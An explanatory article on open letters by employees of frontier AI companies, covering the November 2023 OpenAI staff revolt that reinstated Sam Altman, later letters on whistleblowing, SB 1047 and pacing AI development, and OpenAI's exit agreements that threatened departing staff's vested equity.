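# Open letters by AI company employees on safety and the right to speak out

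## What is a staff letter, and why would an AI company heed one?

A staff letter is a statement that current or former employees sign jointly and address to a company, a government or the public. Since November 2023, people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta have written several about the dangers of artificial intelligence and their own freedom to discuss them. All four are frontier AI companies, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The signatories have wanted different things, from the return of a dismissed chief executive to international preparations for slowing AI research.

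Some of the letters stayed open for signature after publication, so the number of signatures depends on when it was counted. During the OpenAI staff's revolt against their board, Fortune (2023) initially reported that more than 500 of 700 employees had signed. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported 747 of 770 by the end of the same day. For a 2024 statement backing SB 1047, a California bill on the risks of the most powerful models, Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) lists around 120 names and Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* lists 113. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported over 450 signatures on "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter on military uses of AI, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open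 letter urging limits* later reported nearly a thousand. An early copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request to the US government, listed 1,171 people. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 a day after publication, and the programmer Simon Willison quoted 1,324 on his weblog in early August.

Other letters came from a handful of people. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) had thirteen signatories. Two former OpenAI researchers, Saunders and Kokotajlo, wrote the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024). An open letter to the California attorney general had more than 30 signatories, including nine former OpenAI employees (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). Three researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (2026).

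| Date | Addressee | Signatories | Demand | Threat to leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2023 | OpenAI's board | 747 of 770 staff | Directors resign; Sam Altman and Greg Brockman return | Yes, for Microsoft |
| 4 June 2024 | Frontier AI companies | 13 | Four commitments on criticism, anonymous reporting and retaliation | No |
| 22 August 2024 | California's governor and legislative leaders | 2 | Pass SB 1047 | No, both had left |
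| 9 September 2024 | California's governor | 113 to about 120 | Sign SB 1047 | No |
| April 2025 | California's attorney general | More than 30, nine of them former OpenAI staff | Protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission from a for-profit restructuring | No |
| February 2026 | Leaders of Google and OpenAI | Over 450, later nearly 1,000 | Refuse military use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight | No |
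| 28 July 2026 | US government | 1,324 by early August | Support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development | No |
| 8 October 2026 | OpenAI's safety oversight bodies | 3 | Keep outside auditors, models that people can monitor, and open debate | No, OpenAI had fired all three |

### What employees know, and what losing them costs

Only one of these eight letters contained an exit threat, in which staff say they will leave unless they get what they demand. The signatories of the other seven had to rely on other leverage, most likely what they knew.

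*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from June 2024, states that AI companies hold non-public information about what their systems can do, how good the safeguards are and how likely various harms are. The signatories wrote that companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. They argued that until governments oversee the companies effectively, hardly anyone but current and former employees can hold them publicly accountable. State laws have since narrowed this gap in disclosure a little, but much of what matters still happens inside the company before release.

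At OpenAI, Tomek Korbak worked on finding out why the company's newest models had become harder to monitor through their "chain of thought", the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. An outsider would have struggled to notice the change. Korbak and colleagues claim that safety staff "see risks before anyone else". They were contesting their own dismissal when they wrote this, but their work histories make it believable. The claim may become less true, because, as they note, Altman promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. If OpenAI keeps the promise, its staff will no longer be the only people with such access.

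Inside knowledge also makes employees useful witnesses on what a company could reasonably do. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 on the ground that it would slow innovation. The employees who backed the bill replied, in the statement that Axios quotes, that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their models can cause severe harm. Coming from people who build such models, that is harder to wave away than the same sentence from a campaigner. (Not every signatory has run a safety test, of course, and a long list of names hides the difference.)

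None of this obliges a company to listen. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks companies respond to criticism partly because many people in them want to do the right thing, and partly because they fear that if staff conclude they work for "the bad guys", it will be harder to keep them and to hire others. Wiblin was urging staff to speak up when he said this, and he was offering an explanation, not a measured result.

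The signature lists do give him some support, because they show how easily researchers move between rivals. Jan Leike, who once co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems smarter than people, signed in July 2026 as an Anthropic employee. Neel Nanda went from Anthropic to Google DeepMind, and Korbak from Anthropic to OpenAI. Few people have worked on models of this size, and much of what they learn is never published. When one of them leaves for a competitor, the company loses their expertise and the competitor gains it.

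How much a staff letter worries a company depends on what share of its staff sign and who they are. In November 2023, 97 per cent of OpenAI's staff signed one. In July 2026, about 3 per cent did. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) reprints that estimate, which is rough because its headcount comes from LinkedIn. But the 3 per cent included the chief scientist and the chief research officer, and I would give their signatures more weight than two typical names among the 350.

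### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman gave the two kinds of pressure their usual names, exit and voice. Exit means leaving, as when a customer buys elsewhere or an employee resigns, and voice means objecting in the hope of changing the organisation. Exit harms the organisation, but managers have to guess why people are leaving. People who object can tell managers much more about what is wrong, but managers can ignore them.

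Hirschman worried that exit (leaving an organisation) can weaken voice (complaining to it). He saw this in Nigeria's railways, which kept running badly despite competition from lorries because the customers who would have complained loudest had switched. The same could happen at an AI company. If the researchers most worried about safety resign first, the remaining staff will object less, and those who left will lose access to the information that gave their objections weight. Loyalty slows this down because people attached to an organisation stay and argue for longer.

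Yet voice also gains from the possibility of exit, since an employer has more reason to listen to someone who could leave. A letter can combine the two by demanding changes and threatening departure if they aren't made. OpenAI's staff did this in November 2023. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces their letter, in which they listed the changes they wanted, wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone, and said they would go "imminently" unless the board gave way. The job offers made the threat believable, and a threat that nobody believes adds nothing to the demand.

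A public list of signatures also shows everyone how many others agree. An engineer who threatens to resign alone does not know whether colleagues will follow, and the employer can probably manage without one engineer. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*: it "helps establish common knowledge", meaning that people know something and also know that the others know it. Anonymous signatures achieve this only in part. Six of the thirteen people behind the June 2024 letter, including four still at OpenAI, withheld their names, which protected them but left them unable to argue the case in public.

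### What a signatory can lose

Equity makes up much of the pay at these companies, and it can tie people to an employer long after they resign.

Vested equity is a stake in the company that an employee has already earned by working there. For example, an engineer whose grant vests evenly over four years has earned half of it after two. OpenAI employees held their stake as profit participation units (PPUs), which are claims on future profits, not ordinary shares. PPU holders would receive money if OpenAI distributed profits, but they had no shareholder vote to remove a director.

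Staff of a private company cannot sell their equity on a stock exchange. They usually wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which, for example, an investor offers to buy units from staff at a fixed price during a single month. Whoever decides who may take part has a good deal of power over staff, because they cannot spend equity that they cannot sell. Anthropic's staff have depended less on such sales since the company went public in November 2026, in what The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* describes as the biggest initial offering in history.

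Two kinds of agreement restrict what employees may say. A confidentiality agreement is a promise not to reveal a company's non-public information. A researcher would break it by giving a journalist the test results of an unreleased model. A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, even using public facts, so a former employee would break it by writing that the company's published safety report is poor.

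"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", published in June 2024, accepts that companies may protect trade secrets. It objects to any ban on criticism about risk, and to confidentiality agreements so broad that staff can raise concerns only with the company that might be ignoring them. It also asks companies not to retaliate by "hindering any vested economic benefit". A company that can cancel a critic's vested equity, or exclude the critic from a tender offer, can punish criticism without suing. In Hirschman's terms, people can then lose money for using their voice even after exit.

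### OpenAI's structure in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit to raise money from investors, with a cap on what they could earn. The nonprofit's board kept legal control of that company. Its directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. That mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but could not vote out any of the directors.

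An ordinary company's shareholders can replace a board that destroys the value of their shares. OpenAI's investors could not, and neither could its staff, whose PPUs gave them an interest in the company's profits but no say over its directors. Without a vote, anyone who wanted to change the board's course had to use pressure. The staff complained in their letter that the board had told managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That was at least an arguable description of the directors' legal duty.

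OpenAI changed this arrangement in October 2025, when it turned the profit-seeking company into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The renamed OpenAI Foundation controls the corporation.

### Four kinds of letter

A letter against a board seeks to remove the people with final authority over the company. OpenAI's staff wrote the only clear example, and much of the management supported them. Fortune lists Mira Murati, briefly the interim chief executive, among the signatories. Employees who signed were therefore defying the directors but not their own bosses.

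Some staff letters, including the June 2024 letter, object to contract terms that govern whether employees may speak at all. A company can meet their demands by rewriting its agreements, without legislation. Signing can be awkward, because the signatories may still be bound by the terms they object to.

When employees support a law that their employer opposes, they take the disagreement outside the company. Legislators and governors don't risk losing researchers by ignoring a letter, so the signatories matter to them mainly as witnesses. Some signatories defy their employer more directly than others. Of the 113 people whom Tech.co counts as supporters of SB 1047, 37 worked at companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Others had already left the company they were contradicting. The April 2025 letter to California's attorney general similarly appealed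 to a public authority against OpenAI's plans, although most of its signatories came from outside the company.

Employees take much less risk when they sign a letter their employer supports. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. The signatories asked the US government for something they said no company could safely do alone. Mowshowitz quotes statements of support only from OpenAI and Anthropic, so signatories at Google and Meta had senior colleagues on the list but not the same public backing from their employers. That makes it harder to describe the whole letter as corporate lobbying with employees' names attached, as a sceptic might.

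The letter of October 2026 fits none of these kinds well. The three former employees who wrote it had no jobs at OpenAI to risk, and they mostly asked the company to keep its existing practices and promises.

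## How did OpenAI's staff reverse the board's decision in November 2023?

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday, 17 November 2023. Nearly every employee then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft. By the following Tuesday, the board had agreed to reinstate him, and three of its four remaining directors had agreed to leave.

### From dismissal to settlement

The board's only stated reason for removing Altman was that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the directors' work (OpenAI, 2023). Four directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology. They made Mira Murati, the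 chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Greg Brockman, a co-founder, as chairman, but expected him to stay on as an executive.

Brockman quit within hours, which Fortune (2023) interpreted as solidarity with Altman. SiliconANGLE (2023) listed three others who left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, and Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating the risks of AI. Madry's departure suggests that OpenAI's risk researchers did not all side with the board.

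The directors told almost nobody in advance that they planned to remove Altman. Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview, transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, that they expected him to do everything he could to undermine them if he found out. But the secrecy also meant that the decision shocked staff and investors, who had no explanation they could check. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI's next board, also found that the directors had not foreseen the upheaval, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024.

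Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and other investors spent the weekend trying to get Altman and Brockman rehired. On Sunday night Murati told a director that she planned to bring both men back, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Sutskever testified that they also discussed, very briefly, a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Soon after Shear's appointment, Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI unit. It would also take any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them.

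Staff began circulating their letter on Monday. In the letter, which DailyAI reprints in full, they accused the directors of undermining the company by how they dismissed Altman, negotiating in bad faith and never providing written evidence for their allegations. They also objected that the board had replaced Murati within two days, and cited the remark that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever later said this remark arose when executives told the directors that OpenAI would collapse without Altman and that this would defeat its mission, and Toner disagreed.

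In the letter, staff attacked the board's conduct and competence but never claimed that Altman had been candid. Much of the text recounts what "the leadership team" had proposed to the directors. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* took this as a sign that OpenAI's executives were behind the plan to reinstate Altman.

The signatories said they would leave for Microsoft unless all the directors resigned, Altman and Brockman returned, and the board appointed two new lead independent directors. They suggested Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Will Hurd, a former congressman.

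The number of signatures rose throughout Monday. OODA Loop reported 505, and Zahn (2023) reported nearly 600 in *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit*. The Decoder (2023) cited employees' posts on X in which Lilian Weng gave a total of about 650 and Will Depue later gave 730. At 6:43 pm Eastern time, Jones (2023) reported more than 700 in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* reported "over 737", and The Irish Times gave an end-of-day count of 747.

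The totals differ mostly because they were reported at different hours, and none was audited. The figure of 747 came from unnamed people with direct knowledge. The Associated Press, in *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil* (published in The Philadelphia Inquirer), could not confirm that every name on its copy of the letter belonged to an OpenAI employee. An error of a few names would have done little to reassure the directors.

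On Monday, the board was still prepared to find out whether staff would really leave, according to The Irish Times. It reversed its decision on Tuesday, 21 November.

The staff did not get everything they had asked for. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman rejoined the company, but Altman did not get a board seat until March 2024. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, but D'Angelo, whose resignation the staff had also demanded, stayed. Taylor joined the board, and the other new seat went to the economist Lawrence Summers instead of Hurd. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, wrote that observers considered both newcomers friendlier to investors.

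It is hard to say how much the letter contributed to the reversal, because the directors also faced other pressure. Venture capital funds were exploring legal action. Some investors considered writing their stakes down to zero, apparently to push the board into resigning. Hetzner credits the threat of a mass departure with ending the dispute, and says Nadella's promise of jobs made that threat possible.

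Nadella played down his role when he testified in May 2026 in a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk, who accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Nadella denied demanding Altman's return and said Microsoft had asked the board for clarity while preparing to hire OpenAI's staff if necessary. Even if he made no demand, those preparations put pressure on the board. The staff's threat to leave is the most likely reason the board gave way so quickly, since investors had no vote to remove the directors.

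### What made the threat believable

The letter was less firm than the headlines about it. Staff wrote that they "may choose to resign", then said two sentences later that they would do so unless the board met their demands. Nobody had signed a contract with Microsoft. The directors had to judge whether staff would leave, and several things suggested that many would.

First, OpenAI's staff did not need to fear unemployment if they resigned. Besides Microsoft's offer, Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce promised to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, and Mustafa Suleyman invited staff to join his AI start-up, Inflection. Unlike these rivals, Microsoft would already have Altman and Brockman, so whole teams could move there together and keep working under the same leaders.

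OpenAI's managers had also signed the letter, so the board could not rely on them to stay and hire replacements if staff resigned. Sutskever signed too. He had helped start the affair by taking his concerns about Altman to other directors, but now wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in it. The other three directors still supported the dismissal and had a majority without him. But he was the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI, so they had nobody left to make their case inside the company.

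Staff also had money at stake. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were about to buy equity from employees in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to end in early December, and employees had not yet received the money. Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" unless Altman came back. The South China Morning Post reported more cautiously that Thrive was pressing ahead on the assumption that he would return, and that his absence could jeopardize the sale.

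Staff had a strong financial reason to demand Altman's return and little financial reason to stay without him, so the tender offer did little to weaken their threat to leave for Microsoft. Anyone who left would probably miss the sale, but if Altman stayed away, anyone who remained would probably miss it too and would own part of a company that was falling apart.

The sums were large. Best of AI, summarising a report by Business Insider, gives a figure of $2 million over four years for an equity package. (OpenAI's exit agreements could put even the vested part at risk.)

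This doesn't prove that people signed for the money. Toner thought the tender offer influenced some of them, but she also mentioned love for their teams, fear of losing their jobs and belief in the work. Sutskever testified that he had not worried that weekend about losing his equity. For most staff, all of these motives were reasons to sign, so we can't tell from the letter which mattered most.

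Some signatories were bluffing. Current and former employees later told Business Insider that they had not wanted to work for Microsoft, according to Wccftech and DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023). They saw Microsoft as slow and bureaucratic and expected to lose money by moving. Microsoft had promised to match their pay, but only verbally, and some doubted that it would.

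These recollections may exaggerate how many employees would have stayed, because it is easier to call a threat a bluff once nobody has to carry it out. The directors could not have known the number on Monday night anyway. Losing even a third of the staff would have put OpenAI in serious trouble if that third had included the executives and leading researchers.

### How a job offer can multiply signatures

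Whether it made sense for an employee to sign the letter depended on how many others signed. Someone who signed alone risked being dismissed if the board survived, because the directors would know who had called them incompetent. With 700 other names on the letter, the risk was much smaller, since the board could hardly dismiss the whole company.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described situations like this in 1978. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. Someone with a threshold of zero will act alone, and someone with a threshold of five waits for five others.

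In an invented example, a company's ten employees will each sign a letter once it has enough names, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The first three sign in turn. The signing then stops, because everyone else needs to see at least four names.

Now suppose another company promises all ten a job. Losing their current job would hurt less, so each needs fewer colleagues to sign before they will. Assume every threshold falls by one, except the one that is already zero.

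| Situation | Thresholds | Total after each round of signing | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No job offer | 0, 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 of 10 |
| Job offer | 0, 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 10 | 10 of 10 |

The offer made each person slightly more willing to sign before others did, which was enough to take the letter from three signatures to ten, though it did not change anyone's opinion of the board.

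A change in one person's threshold can have the same effect. In the case without a job offer, if one employee's threshold were 3 instead of 4, that employee would supply the missing fourth signature, and the other six would follow one by one. At OpenAI, Sutskever's signature may have persuaded people who were waiting to see whether the board would stay united, but this is a guess because nobody measured the staff's thresholds.

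Two things probably helped the letter spread. Employees were posting the running total on X, so colleagues could see how many had already signed. Each signature also made staying less attractive, because a stake in OpenAI would be worth less if half the staff left. Some employees might therefore have signed late without a strong view about Altman, because everyone else seemed to be leaving.

For this reason, a count of 97 per cent is weak evidence of how strongly people felt. In the job offer example, only two of the ten would have signed alone.

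### Pressure to sign

The last employee in the example might sign because they agree with the letter, or because theirs would be the only name missing. There is some evidence that the second motive played a part at OpenAI.

Business Insider's sources said that some colleagues had felt pressure to sign. Toner said that staff were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics, and that people who had had bad experiences with him found it very hard to object once others began calling for his return. She also said that people inside the company had been told that either Altman would return at once with a board of his choosing or OpenAI would be destroyed, though the eventual settlement brought about neither outcome.

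In a video deposition shown to the jury in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, McCauley said the directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them of "an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Her testimony is second-hand on this point. There is better evidence that staff pressured Sutskever. People familiar with the situation told The Irish Times that staff pushed him over the weekend to change sides. Employees willing to press a co-founder and director could probably also press a junior engineer.

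Before the letter came out, many employees posted the same sentence on X, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and Altman replied to several of them with heart emojis. Most of the posts were probably sincere, but they were also public, so Altman, who might soon be running the company again, could see who had joined in.

The best evidence against coercion as the main explanation comes from Murati, who wanted Altman back despite having serious complaints about him. She testified that he told one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to the Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live, reported that she wanted him back because OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and the board had not followed a process that people could trust. Other employees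 could also have had complaints about Altman and still signed the letter voluntarily.

Some employees did refuse to sign. If the count of 747 out of 770 is right, 23 had not signed by Monday night, though some of them may have been on leave. None of these accounts names a person whom OpenAI punished for refusing. The people who describe pressure to sign also have their own interests. Toner lost her board seat in the revolt, and former signatories may prefer to remember that they had little choice.

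Most of the employees who signed probably wanted Altman back, or at least wanted the company to survive, while a smaller group probably signed because refusing would have made them stand out. Nobody knows how small that group was. This uncertainty weakens an argument Taylor made in 2024, when he answered Toner's criticisms partly by pointing out that over 95 per cent of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement. The figure measures how many employees openly supported the demand, but it can't establish whether Toner's claims about Altman were true, and most signatories were in no position to know.

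### Did the directors act out of concern for safety?

People often describe the dispute as one between a safety-motivated board and a commercially minded chief executive. Musk's lawsuit has since produced a good deal of evidence on this, because most of the participants testified under oath. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever described the directors' reasons, as did Murati, who had talked to the directors about Altman before the dismissal. Altman told the jury he considered himself honest and trustworthy, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026).

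| Who and when | Reason for the dismissal | Place of safety in the account | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board, November 2023 | Lack of candour towards the directors | No specific safety complaint | OpenAI |
| Shear, November 2023 | Did not give one | Denied a "specific disagreement on safety" | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| WilmerHale, March 2024 | Loss of trust between Altman and the board | Ruled out concerns about product safety, security or pace | OpenAI |
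| Toner, May 2024 | Years of withheld or false information | Inaccurate information about safety processes was one example | Transformer |
| Toner, testimony shown in May 2026 | A pattern of problems with honesty and resistance to oversight | Not the stated cause | Associated Press |
| Altman, May 2026 | "Misunderstandings"; he denied trying to deceive the board | None | ABC7 News |

The directors said they dismissed Altman because they could not trust what he told them, and that explanation hardly changed in two and a half years. Nobody in this table says that they dismissed him over a dangerous model. WilmerHale confirmed that the board's original statement accurately described its reasons. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without letting him answer their concerns.

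Only Toner's account connects trust with safety. She said Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well these were working. Most of her other examples have little to do with dangerous AI. She said the directors learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, that Altman hadn't told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper he disliked.

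This is compatible with WilmerHale's findings, because a director can have no objection to a particular product and still conclude that they can't trust what the chief executive says about safety. If that is what happened, the loss of trust came first, and it mattered for safety because the board depended on Altman for its information.

In the lawsuit, Musk's lawyer also contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert whom Musk's side paid to testify, was assuming that this was true when he said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

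Sutskever's testimony gives reason to doubt that anyone on the board had verified the allegation about GPT-4 Turbo. He had included it in a 52-page memo about Altman's behaviour, which he sent to the independent directors before the dismissal. Under questioning in October 2025, he admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He had relied on what Murati told him and had not checked with the colleague whose opinion Altman had supposedly misrepresented. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

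The signatories of the staff letter complained that the directors had never provided written evidence. The directors had Sutskever's memo but kept it to themselves. Sutskever signed the letter, as did Murati, who by his account had supplied most or all of the memo's screenshots. He had sent the memo in a form that disappeared after reading because he feared a leak. If ordinary employees had seen it, some might have judged the dismissal differently, although others might have noticed how much of it was second-hand.

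The directors' choice of Shear is better evidence for the safety label. They chose him partly because he had acknowledged the dangers of AI, according to a person familiar with their thinking cited by the South China Morning Post. The article also reports that Altman and board members, especially Sutskever, had clashed over how fast to develop AI and how to limit its harms. McCauley testified that she doubted whether the board could exercise meaningful oversight just as the stakes for safety were about to rise.

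WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, so its conclusion that safety and pace were not why the board fired Altman deserves weight. But OpenAI released only a summary, so outsiders cannot check how the firm reached that conclusion. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) quotes Taylor as saying that trust had broken down between the old board and both Altman and Brockman.

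On this evidence, the directors removed Altman to protect their ability to supervise him. Calling their decision "safety-motivated" is too strong if it means that they wanted to stop a dangerous product or slow the company down. Given OpenAI's mission, though, supervision included safety, and at least some of the directors cared about that a great deal. Their public statement explained almost none of this. Because the board had never given employees a safety argument, those who signed the letter were not rejecting one.

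The reversal changed who supervised safety at OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, who worked there on preparing for the risks of advanced AI until 2024, told a jury she had worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. The new board set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors.

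## How did OpenAI's exit agreements silence former employees, and why were they withdrawn?

Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing staff that they could lose equity they had already earned unless they signed a release promising never to criticise the company or reveal that promise. OpenAI dropped the ban on criticism within a week of a journalist exposing it, but kept other powers over former employees' equity.

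### How the documents worked together

The penalty came from OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which set the rules of a holding company for OpenAI equity. Anyone who left had 60 days to sign a general release, a promise not to sue over anything that happened up to their departure. If they missed the deadline, their units, including vested ones, would be reduced to zero, and they would have to return any payouts to which they were no longer entitled.

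This clause required the release to be in a form "acceptable to the Company", so a departing employee could not satisfy it by writing a plain promise not to sue. Although the clause itself did not require anyone to stop criticising OpenAI, the company drafted the release and could add almost any other promise it wanted.

It told leavers about the deadline again when they resigned. In a standard letter confirming the resignation, OpenAI (2024) wrote that anyone with vested units had to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". The release itself contained a good deal more than a promise not to sue:

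- The leaver promised not to make disparaging or derogatory statements to anyone, in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. The promise had no end date and no exception for statements that were true. It also protected OpenAI's directors, staff and investors.
- The leaver promised to keep OpenAI's non-public information confidential, including its "staffing, practices, contract provisions and philosophies".
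- The leaver promised to keep the terms of the release secret from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family. If one of them talked, the leaver was liable.
- If the leaver broke any of these promises, OpenAI could take back the equity and recover its legal costs.

In exchange, departing employees kept their vested units. Companies often pay severance for this kind of release, but OpenAI offered people what they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

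A former researcher could break the secrecy clause by honestly telling a journalist why they never discussed OpenAI's safety plans. People outside OpenAI, and many who still worked there, could not tell whether a former employee was content or was keeping quiet because a contract required it.

The release did let people talk to government agencies and take part in concerted activity (joint action by employees over their working conditions). Neither exception gave former employees a clear right to warn the public about a dangerous model.

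OpenAI also gave people little time to decide. The equity agreement allowed 60 days, but the release expired after seven. Someone who let it lapse could in theory ask for another copy, but would depend on OpenAI to send it before the 60 days ran out. In two cases Vox saw, the company held people to the shorter deadline. It told one person who asked for another week that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". When another asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI backpedals on scandalous tactic to silence former employees* (2024), OpenAI had pressured staff this way since at least 2019.

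One former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new documents with a different threat, that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. The equity agreement made this possible because the company that managed the units chose who could sell, how many and at what price.

The same agreement gave OpenAI two further powers. It could force a former employee to sell their units back at fair market value at any time, and it could cancel a person's vested units if it removed them as a holder on certain grounds. One ground was that keeping the person as a holder would be "materially adverse" to OpenAI's interests, which the company could have tried to argue about a prominent critic. Vox described this second power as covering any employee the company dismissed, which is broader than the clause itself.

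### What a leaver stood to lose

Suppose someone leaves OpenAI with vested units worth $1 million (an invented figure). If they sign the exit agreement, they keep the units as long as they never criticise the company. If they refuse, and think there is a one-in-five chance that OpenAI will carry out its threat to take the units, their expected loss is still $200,000.

Exclusion from tender offers could cost a former employee nearly as much as cancellation. They would still own their units, but could sell them only if OpenAI went public or allowed another way to sell. If they thought there was a 40 per cent chance of that, units worth $1 million to a colleague who could sell would be worth about $400,000 to them, and less after allowing for the wait. OpenAI could exclude people from tender offers and still truthfully say that it had never cancelled anyone's equity.

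Former employees who signed were still at risk, because a single critical remark could endanger their whole stake, however little harm it did. Nobody could be sure what OpenAI would count as disparaging, so a cautious person would probably avoid even mild comments.

Refusing to sign mostly benefited other people, since the public might learn something from a former employee's criticism, but the former employee alone would bear the cost. Unsurprisingly, most people gave in, according to Vox.

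Daniel Kokotajlo resigned because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence, and he refused to sign the release. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported that he confirmed giving up what would probably have become a huge sum of money.

His refusal also helped the reporting. Because he had not promised secrecy, he could publicly confirm what he had lost by not signing. People who had signed could be sued for doing the same.

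OpenAI later said that it had never taken away vested equity, even from people who did not sign. If so, Kokotajlo kept his units. But he had no such assurance when he decided not to sign, and under the equity agreement a person in his position would lose all their equity.

### How the agreements became public

Kelsey Piper published her first report in Vox on 17 May 2024. Sutskever and Leike, his co-lead on safety research, had resigned earlier that week. Leike's first public explanation was just "I resigned". Piper had seen the exit agreement, and she wrote that former employees said so little because they had signed it.

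That cannot fully explain every silence. Leike posted a detailed criticism of OpenAI on the same day, before the company had released anyone from its exit agreements, though he may not have signed anything by then. Sutskever's warm farewell message may have been sincere.

OpenAI responded that it had never cancelled any current or former employee's vested equity, and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources considered this a change of policy. When she asked a spokesperson whether it was one, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

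Sam Altman apologised on X the next day. He wrote that the exit documents should never have contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", and that OpenAI had not used it. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." He promised to fix the paperwork, but did not yet release former employees from their promises not to criticise the company.

Piper's second report, on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents and reproduced the most important ones. They made Altman's explanation harder to accept. The equity agreement of 10 April 2023 contained the 60-day rule, and all three signatures on its signature page were Altman's, one for the managing company and two for the equity holders, for whom that company held power of attorney. Jason Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, had signed the letter telling a departing employee to sign within 60 days. The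 release carried the name of Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer.

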